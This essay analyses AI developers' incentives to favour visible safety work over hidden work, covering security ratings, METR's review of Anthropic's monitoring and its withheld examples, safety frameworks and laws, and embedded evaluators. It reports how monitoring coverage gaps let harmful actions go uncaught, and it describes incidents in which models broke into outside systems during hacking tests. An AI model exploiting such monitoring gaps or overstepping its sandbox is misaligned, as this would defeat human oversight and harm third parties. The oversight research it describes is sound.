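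OpenAI scored highest overall, at 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The other five must have averaged about 54 percent, close to the overall average, so the low figure comes mainly from companies for which the study found nothing, rather than from weak performance across the industry.

A zero may mean that a company did little to protect its weights or that it disclosed little of what it did. Companies with poor security have reasons to keep quiet, but so do companies with good security. A list of the employees who can copy the weights would help a thief decide whom to bribe, and a description of the alarms would help a thief avoid them.

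A score of zero can be weak evidence of poor security. In a made-up example, half of a group of companies have good security. Of those, 30 percent disclose enough to score some points, compared with 10 percent of the companies with poor security. A company that scores zero then has a 44 percent chance of having good security, only slightly below the 50 percent an outsider would have assumed before seeing the score. A company that scores points has a 75 percent chance. In this example, a positive score is useful evidence about a company, but a low average is very weak evidence about how secure the industry is.

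The need for secrecy doesn't justify every zero score, because a company can disclose that an outside firm has inspected its defenses, or that it has staff responsible for insider threats, without revealing how the defenses work. Wang and colleagues reasonably treat the lack of such disclosure as a failure of accountability, since a promise that nobody can check does little to reassure the public. Leaving model weights unprotected is a separate failure, and a company could fix either one without fixing the other. A rating that rewarded only disclosure would encourage companies to write about their security before improving it.

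### Monitoring that looks better from outside

Internal monitoring is somewhat easier for outsiders to see than security. An appendix to Anthropic's August Risk Report describes how the company monitors its own use of its models. Some of this monitoring is asynchronous, meaning that it examines activity after the event. Other controls, such as sealed test environments, reviews of code changes and classifiers that can block an action, are meant to prevent harm as it happens. Asynchronous monitoring may help to undo a harmful code change, but it cannot recover stolen weights.

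Outsiders can't judge how well these controls work just from knowing that they exist. If monitoring covers 90 percent of agents' activity and catches 80 percent of the harmful actions it examines, it will catch 72 percent of harmful actions if they are spread evenly across all activity, but none if they all happen in the 10 percent it doesn't cover. Outsiders therefore need to know the coverage, the detection rate and where the gaps are, though even an honest company may prefer not to publish its gaps.

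METR provides the most direct evidence that public accounts of monitoring can be too reassuring. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 20, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims that the company did not intend. Anthropic had rated this risk very low in February and low in August. The reviewers used the internal Risk Report, which contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

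Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

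Researchers who rely on public evidence can only note what is missing and guess why. METR's reviewers could compare the public material with Anthropic's internal documents, and the additional evidence changed their opinion of one safeguard. This finding is hard to explain as a dispute about values, because the reviewers agreed with Anthropic's overall rating.

The reason for their agreement matters a lot for future models. In a simple calculation, the yearly chance of catastrophe is the chance that a model can cause one, times the chance that it would try, times the chance that monitoring fails to stop it. All the figures here are hypothetical, and the chance that it would try stays fixed at 20 percent.

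| Chance that the model is able | Chance of catastrophe if monitoring fails 10% of the time | If monitoring fails 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1% | 5% |

An outsider who badly misjudged the monitoring would still be right that the risk was low with the weaker model, but would miss a risk of 4 percentage points with the stronger one. Readers can't tell from a single rating of "low" whether it depends on weak models or on strong defenses, and only the defenses can keep the rating low as the models improve.

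Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied on Anthropic's internal report and did not test the monitoring themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers say that Anthropic's comments did not change any of their conclusions.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR is independent enough to check Anthropic at all. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and notes that Anthropic could withdraw its access. These are good reasons to give less weight to METR's agreement that the risk was low, but not to doubt its finding about monitoring, since friendship with Anthropic's employees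 would be more likely to soften a criticism than to produce one.

One case can show that a gap between visible and actual safety is possible, but not how common such gaps are. Anthropic publishes more about its monitoring than most developers do, which may be why anyone could find a gap. Other developers may have worse monitoring that no outsider has examined, or better monitoring that they have never described. The review also doesn't show that pressure to look safe caused the weakness. Anthropic's monitoring may have been weak because its use of AI agents grew faster than anyone could build good monitors, rather than because staff neglected it for more visible work.

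Anthropic does not seem to have replied publicly to the October review. It has defended redactions in a later METR study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR reported that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A British parliamentary committee asked about the basis for the redactions. On December 4, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide the missing material because it could help other developers move faster. She accepted that this made it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continued to assess.

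Confidentiality does not always hide this much. In its study of four developers earlier in the year, METR reported that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it noted in the text. How much readers can check therefore depends on the subject as well as the company. Evidence about research speed is commercially valuable, and evidence about monitoring gaps could help someone exploit them.

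### When the developer does not know either

Sometimes a company's public account is wrong because the company itself is mistaken. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organizations' computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside firm had misconfigured the test environment. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 test records.

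That search missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says staff noticed these tests in August, while assembling records to share with METR, and found a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access. Its model Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2 percent) that looked suspicious and found no further incidents as serious as the four.

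For about seven months, neither Anthropic nor anyone grading it knew about the January break-in. The public account in July was incomplete even though the company was trying to disclose what it had found. The mistake came to light during preparation for an outside review, before the reviewers had reached any conclusion. The much larger second search gives better reason to believe the list is now complete, but it relied on Claude to judge the behavior of other Claude models.

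Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to "a failure of operational security", and also to the models' willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task and their tendency to reason their way to a convenient conclusion. The Index would have given Anthropic some credit for testing hacking ability. But none of its 37 indicators would capture well whether someone had checked that the test environment was cut off from the internet, which is an ordinary engineering detail.

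### Research topics that companies have little reason to study

Ratings also reward published safety research, which one of the Index's indicators tracks. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024 into nine research approaches.

Delaney and colleagues recognized that companies may keep some work private for good reasons, particularly work on security and misuse. They therefore also considered how much reason a company would have to study each topic, whatever it had published. They found three topics with few or no papers and little prospect of stronger incentives:

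- Model organisms of misalignment are AI systems that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, so that they can study how bad behavior arises and whether anyone can detect it.
- Multi-agent safety concerns the dangers that arise when many AI systems interact.
- Safety by design means building systems whose basic structure makes them safe, instead of correcting a system that developers have already trained.

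The prediction about model organisms has not held up well. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model with a secret aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. By August 2026, Anthropic was citing experience with this kind of deliberately adversarial training in its Risk Report as one reason to think that its models have no severe hidden misalignment. Experiments on misbehaving models became useful evidence once the company had to defend its risk ratings in public, and that pressure may have drawn more effort into a topic that companies had neglected.

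Incentives to work on multi-agent safety have probably improved only in part. Companies now run large numbers of agents at once, so a developer has a strong reason to stop its own agents from interfering with one another. It has much less reason to study how its agents interact with a competitor's, because it would be paying for research that benefits everyone and could control only its own agents.

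Safety by design shows less sign of change. Companies have invested enormous sums in their present methods, and a safer design that was less capable or took ten years to develop would be hard to justify to investors. In one prominent attempt, LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025 with money from donors, aims to build an AI system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. Delaney and colleagues expected such work to depend largely on governments, philanthropists and universities, and LawZero's donor funding fits that expectation.

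Low visibility explains only part of this neglect. A paper on a model that deceives its makers attracts far more attention than most safety research, and a convincing new design for safe AI would be famous. Companies avoided these topics mainly because the work was slow, of little use in current products, or more valuable to others than to themselves. A rating that gave more credit for published research might therefore not move effort toward these topics, since a company could earn the same credit by publishing research that also improved its products.

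## What do visible commitments achieve that hidden work cannot?

A developer that quietly repairs an internal monitor lowers only its own risk. If it announces a safeguard, rivals can copy it, legislators can require it of everyone, outsiders can notice when it lapses, and employees can remind their managers of the promise. These benefits might make up for the risk reduction that developers lose by favoring visible work.

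Zach Stein-Perlman, who grades AI developers on his website AI Lab Watch, argues that a company that identifies a good safety measure should carry it out and announce it. He says the announcement draws attention to the measure, makes the company more likely to follow through, earns it credit and encourages other companies to do the same. Where it matters, he adds, the company should also demonstrate that it is keeping its word.

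Stein-Perlman wants companies to make some promises conditional. A company could promise to stop deploying a model if the model demonstrably tries to escape, and people who disagree about how likely that is could still agree on the promise. If a measure is costly and does little good unless every leading developer adopts it, a company could promise to adopt it once assured that the others will too.

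The argument for visibility assumes that the company already knows a measure is good, and announcing such a measure usually takes little effort. But once companies get credit for announcements, they may choose measures based on how good they will sound when announced. The case for visibility therefore depends on how large its benefits are in practice.

### Copying by rivals

Safety frameworks are the best-documented example of copying. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks of their own, and four more joined later. MLex (2025) reported that governments expected to see the results before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

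| Period | New frameworks | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1 | Anthropic |
| October 2023 to the Seoul summit | 2 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| After the summit, to March 2025 | 9 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI (a draft) |
| April to December 2025 | 0 | None |

The timing suggests that the Seoul summit strongly influenced companies' decisions to publish safety frameworks. After Anthropic published the first, two companies followed in the eight months before the summit and nine in the ten months after it. All twelve signed the Seoul commitments. Google DeepMind published its framework days before the summit, so the summit may have influenced that one too.

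But the summit also spread Anthropic's idea. The signatories promised to define when a severe risk would be intolerable and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risk below that level. These promises closely resemble the if-then structure of Anthropic's policy, and Williams and Freund say that many companies modeled their frameworks on it. Nobody can say how many of the nine later companies would have acted with only Anthropic's working example or only the governments' deadline.

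However, missing the deadline carried no penalty. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had not published a framework, among them France's Mistral and the Chinese companies 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute graded them in July 2026.

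Companies also copied some parts of safety policies more readily than others. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), all twelve policies mention accountability, safeguards for released models and a process for updates. Nine set thresholds for dangerous abilities, eight give conditions for halting development, and seven address how to draw out a model's full abilities in tests.

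*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the same twelve documents on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51 percent.

That 51 percent is useful evidence against claims that stronger commitments are impractical, because at least one company has already made each commitment it counts. But if companies readily copied good commitments, their scores would be much closer to 51 percent. The gap was largest in governance, where the median was 20 percent and the best existing practices added up to 75 percent. Nine companies scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, although Anthropic had appointed one and banks have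 had such officers for years. The scores measure what companies wrote, so any company may do more or less than its framework promises.

Companies can also copy a rival that weakens its commitments. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding the new reports it introduced. Stelling and colleagues see a related danger in frameworks that judge a model's risk by comparison with competitors' models, since companies could then all lower their standards together.

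In its current policy, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and the cost is comparable. Anthropic can act on this promise only if it can find out about those safeguards.

### Turning practice into law

California's legislature cited existing practice as one reason for SB 53, which it passed in September 2025. The law's text, listed in the AGORA database of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a finding that major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice". The legislature added that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail, so it made reporting compulsory.

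In 2024, the governor vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which would have set up a state board and required developers to adopt comprehensive safety protocols before training their largest models. SB 53 required much less, and Anthropic supported it. The earlier frameworks probably made that support easier, because a company can more easily accept a law that requires what it already does.

Several later rules also resemble things that some developers had already done or promised:

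| Rule | Earlier voluntary practice | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (California, New York) | Twelve published frameworks | Publish a framework and follow it |
| Risk thresholds (EU code of practice) | Thresholds in nine frameworks | Define measurable levels of risk, at least one of which the model has not reached |
| Reports on new models (California, New York) | Safety reports that some developers issued with new models | Publish summaries of risk assessments and of outsiders' part in them |
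| Anonymous reporting by staff (California) | Anthropic's anonymous channel | Provide a channel and investigate what staff report |
| Independent audits (Illinois) | Yearly outside reviews promised by Anthropic and G42 | Undergo an audit every year from 2028 |

Most of these rules require publication or procedures rather than particular safeguards. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that the bill sets no standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to say whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. But the law also requires a large developer to follow its own framework and forbids false statements about doing so, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A safeguard can therefore become compulsory, but only if the developer clearly promises it in that framework.

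New York came closer to regulating the models themselves. Its legislature first passed a RAISE Act that banned deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes how later amendments removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), the final version takes effect in January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

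The EU code specifies in more detail what a framework must contain. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and those that sign must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. California's bill had included audits starting in 2030, but legislators dropped them to reduce opposition.

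A law based on existing practice may require little that the leading companies were not already willing to do. It mainly stops them from withdrawing their frameworks, and it affects large newcomers more because they must write one. It can also make companies more cautious about what they promise, as Anthropic was when it wrote a thin separate framework to satisfy California. It is impossible to tell from these cases whether legislators would have passed stronger laws or none at all without the voluntary frameworks.

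### Promises that outsiders can check

A public promise gives outsiders a standard to hold a company to, whereas they have nothing to complain about when it stops doing something it never announced. At the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let the government's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given the promised access. The journalist then used the missing access to press the government on whether voluntary promises were enough.

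Visible commitments work best when they are specific. Anyone can check whether a company published a framework by February 2025, but a promise to apply appropriate safeguards if a risk becomes severe is much harder to check. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development. All twelve frameworks scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk the company would accept.

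A company can also change its promise before anyone tests it. Google DeepMind and xAI both revised their frameworks during the study, and Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions weakened commitments or made them less specific without a clear explanation. The companies may have made these changes because of something they had learned, but outsiders could not tell. California has since required large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change, which makes such revisions easier to judge.

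Noticing a broken promise does little by itself to enforce it. Mistral and Zhipu were well over a year past the Seoul deadline when the Future of Life Institute graded them. A broken promise probably does more harm to a company such as Anthropic, whose recruits and customers may have chosen it partly for its reputation on safety.

### Promises that employees can cite

Managers may find it harder to cancel a safety project if the company has promised it publicly. The best evidence is Holden Karnofsky's account of how Anthropic's policy made protection against jailbreaks a company-wide goal. This is one account by someone who helped design the policy, and other companies have published nothing comparable.

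A public promise can also help protect employees who report that a safeguard has been dropped. California protects certain employees at AI developers who report violations of SB 53. The law requires a large developer to follow its published framework, so dropping a safeguard promised there can be a violation. If the company had never published the safeguard, an employee who reported its removal would generally need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, which is harder to prove than a broken promise.

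This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier draft also covered contractors, but legislators removed them. New York's law has no whistleblower protections. Companies' own frameworks seldom make up for these limits. Anthropic promises an anonymous channel and protection from retaliation, but eight of the twelve frameworks scored 10 percent or less on encouraging staff to speak up.

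A commitment to visible safety work can protect that work from product deadlines, but it can also make hidden work easier to postpone, because employees can cite only what the company has promised. If the company has made a promise about classifiers, an engineer who wants a week to fix an obscure weakness in its network can't cite that promise, and the week may go to a colleague who can.

### Wei Dai's objection

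All four benefits assume that making progress on problems people can see makes AI safer overall. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, argues that it may do the opposite. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. An illegible problem is one that they find obscure or hard to understand, or have a blind spot about. The argument goes as follows:

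1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy a very advanced AI system, or to allow others to deploy it, while a legible problem appears unsolved.
2. They may well deploy it while illegible problems remain unsolved.
3. Solving legible problems therefore brings deployment forward.
4. Earlier deployment leaves less time to solve the illegible problems, and some of those could lead to catastrophe.

Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or negative expected value. Making an illegible problem highly legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders would then wait for a solution.

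Whether a problem is legible is a separate question from whether outsiders can observe the work on it. Repairing a classifier for biological weapons is hidden work on a legible problem, since any leader can see why a model should not help terrorists. But published commitments do mostly address legible problems. Stelling and colleagues found that frameworks tend to focus on known categories such as weapons and hacking, and that most companies scored near zero for commitments to look for unknown risks. If Dai is right, a framework could make matters worse by working as intended, because a developer that meets all its published conditions will feel free to release the model.

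A made-up example shows how much depends on the first premise. Suppose an advanced AI system has one legible problem and one illegible problem, each with an independent 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if unsolved at deployment. Extra safety work would solve the legible problem in year 6 instead of year 10. Other researchers have a 10 percent chance each year of solving the illegible problem.

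| What leaders do | Chance of catastrophe without the extra work | With the extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until someone solves the legible problem | 17% | 27% |
| Deploy in year 6 regardless | 63% | 27% |

If leaders would otherwise wait, the extra work raises the risk because it removes four years in which someone might have solved the illegible problem. If they would deploy in year 6 regardless, the extra work prevents them from releasing a system with two unsolved problems. With these numbers, the extra work does more harm than good only if the chance that leaders would wait is above 80 percent.

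### Would leaders wait?

Many replies to Dai question whether leaders would hold back a system because of an obvious problem. One commenter recalled that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Another doubted that a poor document describing a model's intended behavior would lead Anthropic to delay the model. If so, improving that document would make the model safer without bringing its release forward.

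Dai answered that the argument can be restated to cover only problems that are likely to delay deployment. That makes the first premise true by definition, but the conclusion then applies to fewer problems. A company could work on all the others without shortening the time available.

Events in 2026 support both sides. OpenAI restricted its Astra model after a breach, and Anthropic delayed a model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards against hacking, so some leaders do wait when a danger is obvious. Faster work on those safeguards could haveels let Anthropic release its model earlier, which is consistent with Dai's argument. But Anthropic waited weeks rather than years, and OpenAI's executives had earlier gone ahead with testing despite employees' security warnings. These models were also far less dangerous than the ones Dai has in mind, so the cases do not show what leaders would do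 when the stakes are much higher.

### Can hidden problems become visible?

Other replies concern the illegible problems themselves. One commenter argued that researchers often make the most progress on a problem just as it becomes legible, because they can then reproduce it in experiments and test solutions. By this reasoning, someone who left a problem as soon as leaders understood it would miss the best time to work on it. Dai compares problems that are equally easy to solve, so the argument does not cover cases where legibility makes one easier.

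Work on legible problems may also be a necessary step toward solving illegible ones. Dai attributes a version of this reply to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Training current models on people's ratings of their answers, for example, could teach researchers how to align later models whose work people cannot judge directly. Dai questions how much work on illegible problems depends on such steps, and asks whether even less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on. A commenter went further, arguing that this kind of training makes some illegible problems worse.

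Critics also objected that the argument advises against something good because other people might respond badly, and that the same reasoning could be used to oppose almost any improvement. Dai replied that the usual case against making AI more capable has the same form, since a more capable system does harm only if somebody deploys it before it is safe. One critic saw a difference in degree, because capabilities research directly builds the dangerous system.

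Several readers wanted examples of illegible problems. Dai initially gave none, reasoning that most readers would misunderstand or dismiss a truly illegible problem, but later published a list. People disagree about which problems belong on such a list, so the difficulty is not only a matter of presentation. One commenter mentioned that humans might gradually lose influence to AI systems that nobody deliberately put in charge. Some researchers find this danger obvious, while others think it disappears once developers can control their systems.

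The argument therefore depends on three unknowns: how often leaders would wait, how quickly researchers are making progress on the problems leaders overlook, and how much damage those problems would do. If researchers were making no progress on the illegible problem in the example, waiting would not help and the extra work would do no harm. Dai's case is strongest when leaders are very cautious about the problems they understand and other researchers are making steady progress on the rest.

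Visible commitments can also make illegible problems legible, which is the kind of work Dai considers most valuable. Anthropic's 2026 policy added a category for sabotage by models with extensive access to sensitive systems, including the risk that a model tampers with the training of its successors. A few years ago, few politicians would have recognized this as a problem. With a published category, they have a name for it and regular reports to read.

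### When a larger effort makes up for a worse one

Outside pressure is most likely to lower risk at companies that do little safety work. A company with hardly any safety staff has little hidden work to neglect, so almost all the safety work it does in response is new. At companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, responding to the same pressure takes up the time of specialists who might otherwise be repairing monitors or securing networks. The scale effect is therefore likely to outweigh the composition effect at the companies with the worst records, provided the pressure leads to real tests and safeguards.

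A leading developer's visible work can still be worthwhile if its rivals learn from it. In the budget example, a strong reward for visible work lowered the developer's risk reduction by a fifth. If copying the developer's safeguards increased risk reduction by 4 percent at each of five rivals of the same size, together they would make up the loss. This assumes that the same improvement is equally valuable at any of the six companies.

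However, rivals have to copy the safeguard itself, not just the document that describes it. Google and xAI had both published frameworks by July 2026, when FAR.AI found that attackers could cheaply defeat their models' safeguards. A classifier that resists attack would make a good visible commitment, because outsiders can test it and rivals can build their own with money and computing power as well as scarce staff. A promise to publish another policy can attract as much praise and as many imitators without stopping any attacks.

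## How can safety signals be made to follow risk more closely?

Several remedies could make praise for a safety measure better reflect what it achieves. They would give outsiders better information, make false claims riskier for developers, or make tests harder to prepare for. Each has drawbacks, and a developer could use any of them to appear safer without reducing risk.

### Confidential ratings in the nuclear industry

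In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect every plant. About every two years, a team of roughly 20 people, some on loan from other plants, visits each site. The team watches operators at work, examines maintenance and interviews staff. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5, but publishes neither the rating nor the report.

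Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), explains why executives cared about ratings the public never saw. At a yearly meeting, INPO's president showed the assembled chief executives every company's ratings by name. Those with good ratings had reason to be angry at those with bad ones, since another meltdown could turn the public against the whole industry. Under federal law, all reactor owners also share the bill if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. The industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums, so a poor rating costs a company money as well as embarrassing its chief executive.

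This arrangement addresses the information gap because the reward comes from people who understand the work. Secrecy helps because staff can discuss mistakes without the press reporting them. A plant also can't use its rating to impress the public, so it has less reason to favor whatever the public would notice.

American reactors improved greatly after 1980. The average plant produced a little under 60 percent of its maximum output that year and has produced about 90 percent since the early 2000s. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor to less than one. But INPO's contribution is unknown. Every nuclear operator joined, so researchers have no group of non-members like the one King and Lenox used to study chemical companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, also tightened its rules in the same years, and owners earn more from a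 plant that rarely shuts down.

Such inspections can fail to change how a plant is run or miss serious damage. INPO criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The NRC shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The owner's top executives left only after the shutdown, when INPO was also pressing for new management. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Both INPO and the NRC had visited the plant during the years when the damage developed.

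Confidential inspection is also expensive. Around 2010, INPO had roughly 400 staff and an annual budget of about $100 million for 104 reactors. The public has to take the results on trust. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold INPO safety reports that a campaign group had requested. A company could exploit that secrecy by advertising that inspectors had visited without disclosing what they found.

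AI developers would find it hard to copy INPO exactly. Most power companies served separate regions, so they could lend each other inspectors without revealing much to a competitor. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Google's training systems would learn valuable trade secrets. AI developers also have no duty to pay for one another's accidents. Using inspectors from independent organizations avoids exposing secrets to competitors, and two developers began admitting such inspectors in autumn 2026.

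### Inspectors inside AI companies

Until recently, outsiders usually tested models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks come from models that a company uses only internally, and many depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use.

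In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access to Anthropic, and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. The resulting arrangements differ considerably:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Risks from Anthropic's models, with access like that of the company's own risk assessment teams | Anthropic cannot veto findings. It can require redactions in agreed categories and decides what falls within them |
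| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would detect it | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Nothing about internal-only models; OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information |
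| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | It plans to publish findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports the terms for Anthropic, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the other four arrangements on November 16. OpenAI's terms are narrower than Anthropic's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages.

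Access to employees matters because they know about problems that no document mentions. If someone who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An employee worried about a neglected safeguard might stay silent, especially after the disputed firings in September. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

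In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the program and praises the choice of evaluators, but concludes that it does not fulfill Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. That makes Goodfire a weak check on OpenAI. But its work could lower risk more than an outside report would, because the engineers who receive its findings can act on them immediately.

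One strength of the OpenAI agreements is that they let evaluators disclose limits on their work. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and it will tell the public what further access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency". If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal and its effect on the conclusions. A redaction then has a downside for the company, because readers know that a gap exists and how much it matters.

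### Making hidden work count

An inspector can report whether a safeguard works without explaining how to defeat it. If a developer moves ten engineers from published evaluations to internal monitoring, an inspector who has tested the monitors can confirm that the monitors now catch more, without revealing which actions they still miss. Outsiders then have no reason to suspect that the engineers were moved to the next product instead.

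The earlier example of a safety budget of 100, with a strong reward for visible work (*s* = 3), gives an idea of how accurate the inspector must be. Suppose an inspector's reports let outsiders reward hidden work as well, at a fraction *q* of the rate that would match its value. The developer then maximizes

(1 + *s*)√v + 2(1 + *qs*)√h.

| Fraction of the proper reward for hidden work, *q* | Visible work | Hidden work | Risk reduction |
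|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 17.9 |
| 0.25 | 57 | 43 | 20.7 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 61 | 21.9 |
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 22.4 |

At *q* = 0.5, the inspector's reports recover almost nine tenths of the loss, so a fairly crude inspection may be well worth having, provided it rewards hidden work. If inspectors mostly read policies and interviewed managers, they would increase the reward for visible work and make the split between visible and hidden work worse.

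METR's work at Anthropic shows how much an inspector can convey without publishing the underlying data. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said it might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was defensible but could easily have misled readers, and only someone with the private figures could have corrected them.

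In the same assessment, METR could state its main conclusions and describe what Anthropic had redacted, but it said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Because readers could not see this evidence, they had to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sees a basic problem with private auditing of AI. An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make safety claims precise enough for anyone to verify. Cotra argues that the field can't develop standards if it relies on judgments whose basis nobody else can examine. INPO's inspectors could at least draw on many years of experience with reactors.

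As a partial solution, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims and let evaluators try to disprove them. At OpenAI, for example, Apollo will examine the claim that models have not tried to undermine human control during internal use. Outsiders can dispute a specific public claim even when much of the evidence remains private. Some evidence could also be published later, once it no longer helps competitors.

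Inspection takes up scarce specialists on both sides, since the developer's staff have to show the inspectors how the systems work. It is also only for appearance if the developer can choose a friendly inspector or end the arrangement when the findings are unfavorable. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no shares in the company. But Gyges argues that METR's staff would fail the stricter tests of independence that apply to accountants. In METR's study of four developers in early 2026, the companies approved what METR disclosed, and the need for good relations with them influenced how METR designed the study. Public funding and a legal right of access would reduce this dependence. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal for government support by December 15.

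### Making false statements costly

Safety signals are also distorted because a company can gain from an exaggerated safety claim and lose little if someone exposes it. Legal liability addresses this incentive, and the penalty depends greatly on where the claim appears and how specific it is.

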